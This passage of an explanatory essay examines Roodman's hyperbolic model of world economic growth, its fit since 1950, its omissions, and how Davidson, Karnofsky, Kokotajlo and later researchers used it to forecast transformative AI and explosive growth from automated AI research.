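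Treating history as a series of episodes can therefore lead to a more abrupt forecast than Roodman's curve does. Such a forecast also has a weaker basis, because Hanson had only two or three past transitions from which to estimate the size and timing of the next. Garfinkel's transition, unlike Hanson's, does not imply that another will follow. Choosing between their views depends less on growth statistics than on whether some new technology could change the economy as much as farming or industry did.

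Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) presents another version of the episodic view. He found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year, instead of by equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. He also found that the yearly gain itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

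In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) again found that the additive pattern fitted better than the exponential one, using more evidence from several countries and from professional forecasts. This is awkward for a hyperbolic model, in which percentage growth should rise between the breaks as well as at them. The conflict is indirect, because GWP also grows with population and capital. But technology is the input that makes growth accelerate in Roodman's theory, and in these studies technology's percentage growth slows for decades at a time.

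### The slowdown since the 1960s

The years since 1950 provide the best data and the clearest evidence against the model. The table compares actual growth in each period with the rate that Roodman's preferred estimates imply, given GWP at the start of the period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
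| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Growth was far above the fitted rate in the 1950s and 1960s and has been below it since the 1980s. GWP rose more than fivefold from 1970 to 2019. With a scale effect of 0.55, this increase should have made growth about two and a half times as fast, but growth was slower in the 2010s than in the 1960s.

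The usual explanation is the demographic transition, in which families became smaller as societies grew richer, so extra output no longer led to extra people. According to the United Nations figures Roodman cites, the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. Roodman, like the economist Oded Galor, attributes the fall to the rising value of education.

Slower population growth accounts directly for a little over half of the fall in GWP growth between the 1960s and the 2010s. In Roodman's data, population growth fell from about 2.0% a year to 1.2%, while growth in income per person fell from 3.0% to 2.4%. But the model implies that GWP growth should have risen, and the direct effect of population is too small to explain why it didn't. If population had kept growing at its 1960s rate and income per person had grown as it actually did, GWP would have grown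 by about 4.4% a year in the 2010s, well short of 6%.

The rest of the explanation has to be indirect. Fewer births mean fewer future inventors, and the loss builds up over generations. Education works against this loss, since a society that spends more on skills and research can keep improving its technology without more people. On Roodman's account, reinvesting output in this way would still drive growth. The record since 1970 suggests this has been enough to keep growth going but not to speed it up.

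Roodman doesn't regard the slowdown as decisive. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and half a century is short on the scale of his data. But it is longer when measured in doublings of output, which fit the model better than years do. A hyperbolic process should speed up with each doubling, and gross world product has doubled more than twice since 1970, so the slowdown counts against the model far more than a fifty-year pause in the Bronze Age would.

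### Growth since 2019

World output has so far grown more slowly than forecast. A smooth hyperbolic curve with B = 0.552 that reaches infinity in 2047 puts output in 2026 about 68% above its 2019 level, which requires average growth of 7.7% a year. Actual growth has been much closer to 3% a year, which would raise output by only 23% over the same seven years.

The shortfall is large, but it doesn't refute the model as fitted, because the fitted random shocks are unrealistically large. Roodman's estimates imply that about one in six simulated paths starting from 2019 would have grown by 23% or less by 2026. If the shocks were realistic in size, seven years of growth at less than half the predicted rate would be much harder to attribute to bad luck.

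Slow growth also delays the explosion without removing it. Restarting the model in 2026 with output 23% above its 2019 level and the same parameters moves the median year from 2047 to about 2051. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's series gave 2031, so the next nineteen years of data had already delayed the date by sixteen years.

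## What does the prediction mean, and how did Open Philanthropy use it in thinking about AI?

Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the model has left the range of conditions it can describe. He takes the idea from Johansen and Sornette, who wrote that singularities exist only in the mathematics but point to a coming change of regime. He compares the model to classical physics, whose equations work at everyday speeds but fail near the speed of light, where something that was safe to ignore becomes important.

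Roodman also considers a simpler explanation, that the best model of the past may be a poor model of the future. Aeronautics advanced much less in the fifty years after the first moon landing than in the fifty years before it, and technology in general may be running into limits. He would still rather keep the long-run pattern and look for what it leaves out, because declaring that the pattern has ended adds an assumption. This is a reasonable way to organise the inquiry, but the slowdown since the 1960s is independent evidence that the pattern has changed.

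### What the equation leaves out

In the equation, output turns into new technology and capital at once, and every improvement spreads around the world instantly. This simplification causes little error when the economy grows by 1% a year, but Roodman doubts that it would hold at 1% an hour, when output would double about every three days. With a delay between steps, output can still become enormous, but it can't reach infinity. In his example of the economy that reinvests once a generation, output is finite after any number of generations.

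People in the model also never change their plans. The model fixes the share of output that goes into each input, apart from a set adjustment for the level of technology. This simplification is tolerable when an economy is settling into steady growth, because conditions change slowly. But if the economy were heading for infinity or zero, people would see their circumstances change radically and would respond, as parents in richer societies did when they chose to have fewer children.

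Finally, Roodman's model leaves out production's dependence on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. The economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly complained that standard growth models obscure this dependence. Roodman's four-input economy does hold natural resources constant, which slows growth but doesn't prevent an explosion.

### From explosion to collapse

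Roodman let the stock of natural resources vary to see what would happen if growth used up its own resources. The stock starts at 1 and renews at 0.1% a year, while each unit of output uses up 0.01 units. It therefore begins to shrink once output exceeds a tenth of what remains. Everything else matches the simulated economy that exploded around 1800.

At first, resources accumulate slowly, which raises output and brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Then output shoots up, uses resources far faster than they renew, and falls to zero when they run out.

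The collapse is so abrupt because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 in production. Losing half of them lowers output by just 7% if the other inputs stay the same, so the economy keeps growing until almost nothing is left. It also keeps using resources at the same rate per unit of output, however scarce they become. In a real society, rising prices would signal the shortage, and people could switch to other materials or sources of energy. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly for this reason. He didn't fit it to data, so it doesn't indicate how likely a collapse is. But it shows that a model of accelerating growth need not end in infinity, so the infinity in the simpler version is not a good reason to reject all such models.

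### Roodman's two conclusions

Roodman concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion of some kind will follow, finite but possibly very large. He considers AI the most plausible cause, because computers perform basic operations about a million times faster than brains do and researchers are getting better at making them do what brains do. He imagines that AI systems may one day do the economic accounting and include the welfare of artificial minds in gross world product. His argument that AI would be the cause does not come from the statistics, since the fitted equation does not include AI.

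He also concludes that the human system is less stable than theories of steady growth imply. Output might spike, plunge, or do one after the other. Besides resource depletion, he mentions climate change, nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and an AI disaster as possible causes of a plunge. A wide range of possible futures gives a funder like Open Philanthropy a reason to work on making the bad ones less likely.

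Roodman partly acknowledges a weakness in his case for instability. He derived it from models with fixed investment rates, in which people don't respond to changing conditions, and such responses might steady the system. His model is unstable partly because of that assumption, just as Solow's is stable because Solow assumed steady growth in technology and labour.

### How much weight should the outside view get?

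The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they supplement the details of a case with statistics about similar cases. Roodman offers his model as that kind of supplement. He doesn't want it to override the usual forecast of 2.5% growth or less, and expects to learn more from comparing the two where they disagree. The comparison exposes the usual forecast's assumption that income per person will keep growing steadily. Economists have no simple theory of why it has done so for two centuries.

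An outside view is most reliable when there are many past cases. Someone estimating the cost of a railway, for example, can look up what hundreds of others cost. There is only one world economy, so Roodman's statistics come from successive periods of a single history, and the early periods are poorly known. He warned against taking the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously, since Hanson's series of growth modes is arguably an outside view too.

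Roodman went further in his reply to Garfinkel, arguing that the expected value of future output (the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is infinite under the fitted model. Someone who gives 99% weight to a forecast of stagnation and 1% to the model must then also expect infinite output on average. In practice, he argued, giving the model even a little weight should raise the probability that a forecast assigns to extreme outcomes.

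The average is infinite only because the model lets output explode to infinity, which Roodman says can't literally happen. The fitted equation even gives a tiny but positive probability that output becomes infinite within a year. That makes expected output next year infinite too, which is not a sensible basis for planning.

If the extreme outcome is finite rather than infinite, the average forecast depends on how large that outcome could be. Growth of 2.5% a year from 2019 would multiply world output by 7.4 by 2100. Adding a 1% chance that output reaches 100 times its 2019 level raises the average forecast only to 8.3 times. If the 1% outcome is 1,000 times the 2019 level, the average is 17, and if it is 10,000 times, the average is 107. The median hardly moves in all three cases. Roodman's equation can't provide a size for the extreme outcome because it has no upper limit. The argument still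 supports a weaker claim, that a forecaster should leave some room for very large finite changes even when ordinary growth is the most likely outcome.

### Davidson's assessment

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, used a measurable version of this idea, which was AI that makes GWP grow by about 20–30% a year. In a draft report, she estimated a probability of about 50% that such AI would arrive by 2050 and 80% that it would arrive by 2100. These figures would be far too high if economists had strong grounds for expecting 3% growth for the rest of the century.

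Her colleague Tom Davidson set out to check. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) explained that the answer mattered for how much priority to give the risks of advanced AI over other causes. He defined explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, at which output doubles every two to three years. His longer study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), starts from Roodman's model, which gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

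Economists did not expect explosive growth. In the most recent survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not include a question about explosive growth.

Davidson did not take the model's date as his own forecast, because he trusts the model only for periods when output feeds back into the supply of labour. The model in effect assumes that more output leads to more people, who produce more ideas and so more output. In his account, the demographic transition broke this loop in the richer countries around 1880. Income per person there has since grown at a roughly constant rate. World growth kept rising until about 1960, which he attributes to poorer countries catching up.

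He also corrected for the model's overestimate of current growth. When he adjusted the model to start from 3.5%, the recent world rate, the median date for explosive growth moved from 2043 to about 2075. Starting from 2%, closer to growth in the richest countries, moved it to 2110 or later. He warned that these adjustments might go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow, but the overestimate is still a large part of why the model's original date is so early.

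### How AI could restore the feedback

If a company developed robots that could do any human job more cheaply than a person, total labour would be human labour plus robot labour, and society could increase it by spending output on more robots. Robots would then take the role population once had in the feedback loop, with more ideas raising output, more output funding more robots, and more robots producing more ideas.

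AI workers would also change the returns to investment. In Solow's model, each extra machine adds less to output than the last because the number of workers doesn't rise with it. If investment could add AI workers as well as machines, doubling both would double output, and returns would no longer diminish. Growth would then depend on how productive the technology is. If technology doubled the output from a given stock of machines and AI workers, and society reinvested the same share, the stock would grow twice as fast, before subtracting wear and tear.

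This gives accelerating growth even if technology improves at a steady rate, as in Solow's model. The growth rate then rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date, so the case for explosive growth doesn't depend on a singularity. If AI also speeds up research, the feedback is stronger and can produce hyperbolic growth, even when ideas are getting harder to find.

The argument holds only if AI can replace people in a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technology to use. In one model that Davidson discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and growth stays high only if further tasks are continually automated. A few essential tasks that only people can do might limit overall growth.

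Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a probability of more than a third that it then produces such growth. He also gave a probability of at least 25% to a slowdown in which the world economy takes about fifty years to double, growing about 1.4% a year. His own estimate is far more cautious than the 50% by 2043 that he obtained from Roodman's model.

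### Benjamin Jones's objections

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed the study and thought 30% growth "very unlikely". In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he objected to the argument that growth might rise tenfold to 30% because it has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. That ratio depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the rate was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The rise of about three percentage points is much less sensitive to the distant past, and it offers no precedent for a jump to 30%.

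Jones also asked what such growth would involve. At 30% a year, output per person would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, which he rounds to 1,000. Income per person in the United States is now only about 100 times the level needed for survival. Companies would have to replace most of their equipment every few years, and the owners and workers who stood to lose would lobby governments to prevent this.

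His main objection is bottlenecks. In 2018, one farmer with a combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours. Such advances in farming now add little to GDP, because food has become cheap and farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent. Spending shifts towards whatever remains hard to produce. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but building more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Research has bottlenecks too. Even a brilliant AI physicist might have to wait years for a new particle collider.

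Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds. He added that some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about a hundred times average world income. Raising everyone to that level within 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year, and he argued that this would not require much new infrastructure. The first reply is fair, though it shows only that an unprecedented rate isn't impossible. The second is less convincing, because a million-dollar lifestyle includes large houses and frequent flights, and providing these for billions of people would take a lot of construction. Davidson's argument is stronger for services such as medical advice, teaching and legal work, where one capable AI system could be copied many times. He concedes that these services would become a smaller part of the economy as they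 became cheap.

### A rebuttal and a forecast

Holden Karnofsky used the long-run pattern in his blog series "The Most Important Century". In *The Duplicator*, he imagined a machine that makes instant copies of people. It would restore the link from output to population, and he argued that the economy would then grow explosively. Advanced AI could have a similar effect. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he argued that a prediction of transformative AI within decades is less extraordinary than it sounds and shouldn't face an unusually high burden of proof.

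In a July 2021 note on economic history for Cold Takes, Karnofsky asked what would follow if the data turned out not to show gradual acceleration. Roodman's extrapolation would need replacing. The theoretical case that AI could cause explosive growth would still hold, though with less historical support. Karnofsky's answer to people who regard constant growth as the natural state of affairs would also hold, because a history of distinct growth modes contradicts that view too. He expected his conclusions to remain about right and the arguments for them to be somewhat weaker.

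The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the model to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, he measured Roodman's graph with a ruler and found that output on the median path doubles between about 2037 and 2040. Cotra's definition requires the economy to more than double within four years of transformative AI, so he put its arrival at around 2037. He also read off, very roughly, a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030.

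Kokotajlo began by advising people not to use these dates, because Cotra's method drew on more relevant information and because the explosion date projected by Roodman's model had kept moving later as new data came in. He suggested that anyone who used the model anyway should choose a considerably later median and a much wider range. He still thought the model was useful for countering the claim that transformative AI would be unprecedented or inconsistent with historical trends.

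That use relies on little of the model. To answer someone who says growth has always been about 3%, it is enough to show that growth was once far slower, which even Benjamin Jones accepts. The answer holds even if the scale effect isn't 0.55, or if growth sped up only once, at the industrial revolution. It removes a reason for dismissing explosive growth but doesn't establish how likely such growth is.

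For the model to give a forecast, its equation must hold now, including the feedback from output to labour or to something that does the same job. If Davidson is right, that feedback is broken and only something like advanced AI could restore it. A date from the model then assumes that the necessary AI is already at work, so it can't help predict when that AI will arrive.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

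More recent work directly examines the effects of automation. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) reviews models in which AI can do essentially all work. Other work focuses on AI research, where AI systems could help build their successors. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated a more than 60% chance that AI research and development will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028.

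Such research would keep accelerating if improvements in AI increased the amount of research faster than further improvements became harder to make. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability doubles the amount of research that AI systems do, but the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all of them together take four times as long as the first. This is hyperbolic growth again, with a scale effect of about 0.42. If each doubling required more than twice as much research as the last, progress would slow down.

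Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself, at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out a difficulty for such estimates. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, but researchers can only work in parallel if there are enough separate useful tasks. The article still concludes that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but that the usual empirical case for this is weaker than it looks.

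*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

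The singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation is also an infinity, so Roodman's cautions about delays and physical limits apply to it. But they calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, while Roodman fitted his model to twelve thousand years of world output. Better estimates of ancient population could change Roodman's scale effect considerably without affecting their six-year figure. The uncertain quantities are now how quickly AI can take over research tasks, how much harder each advance is than the last, and how much research can go on at once. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* still opens with a graph of world output over two thousand years as an illustration, but its argument is about AI.
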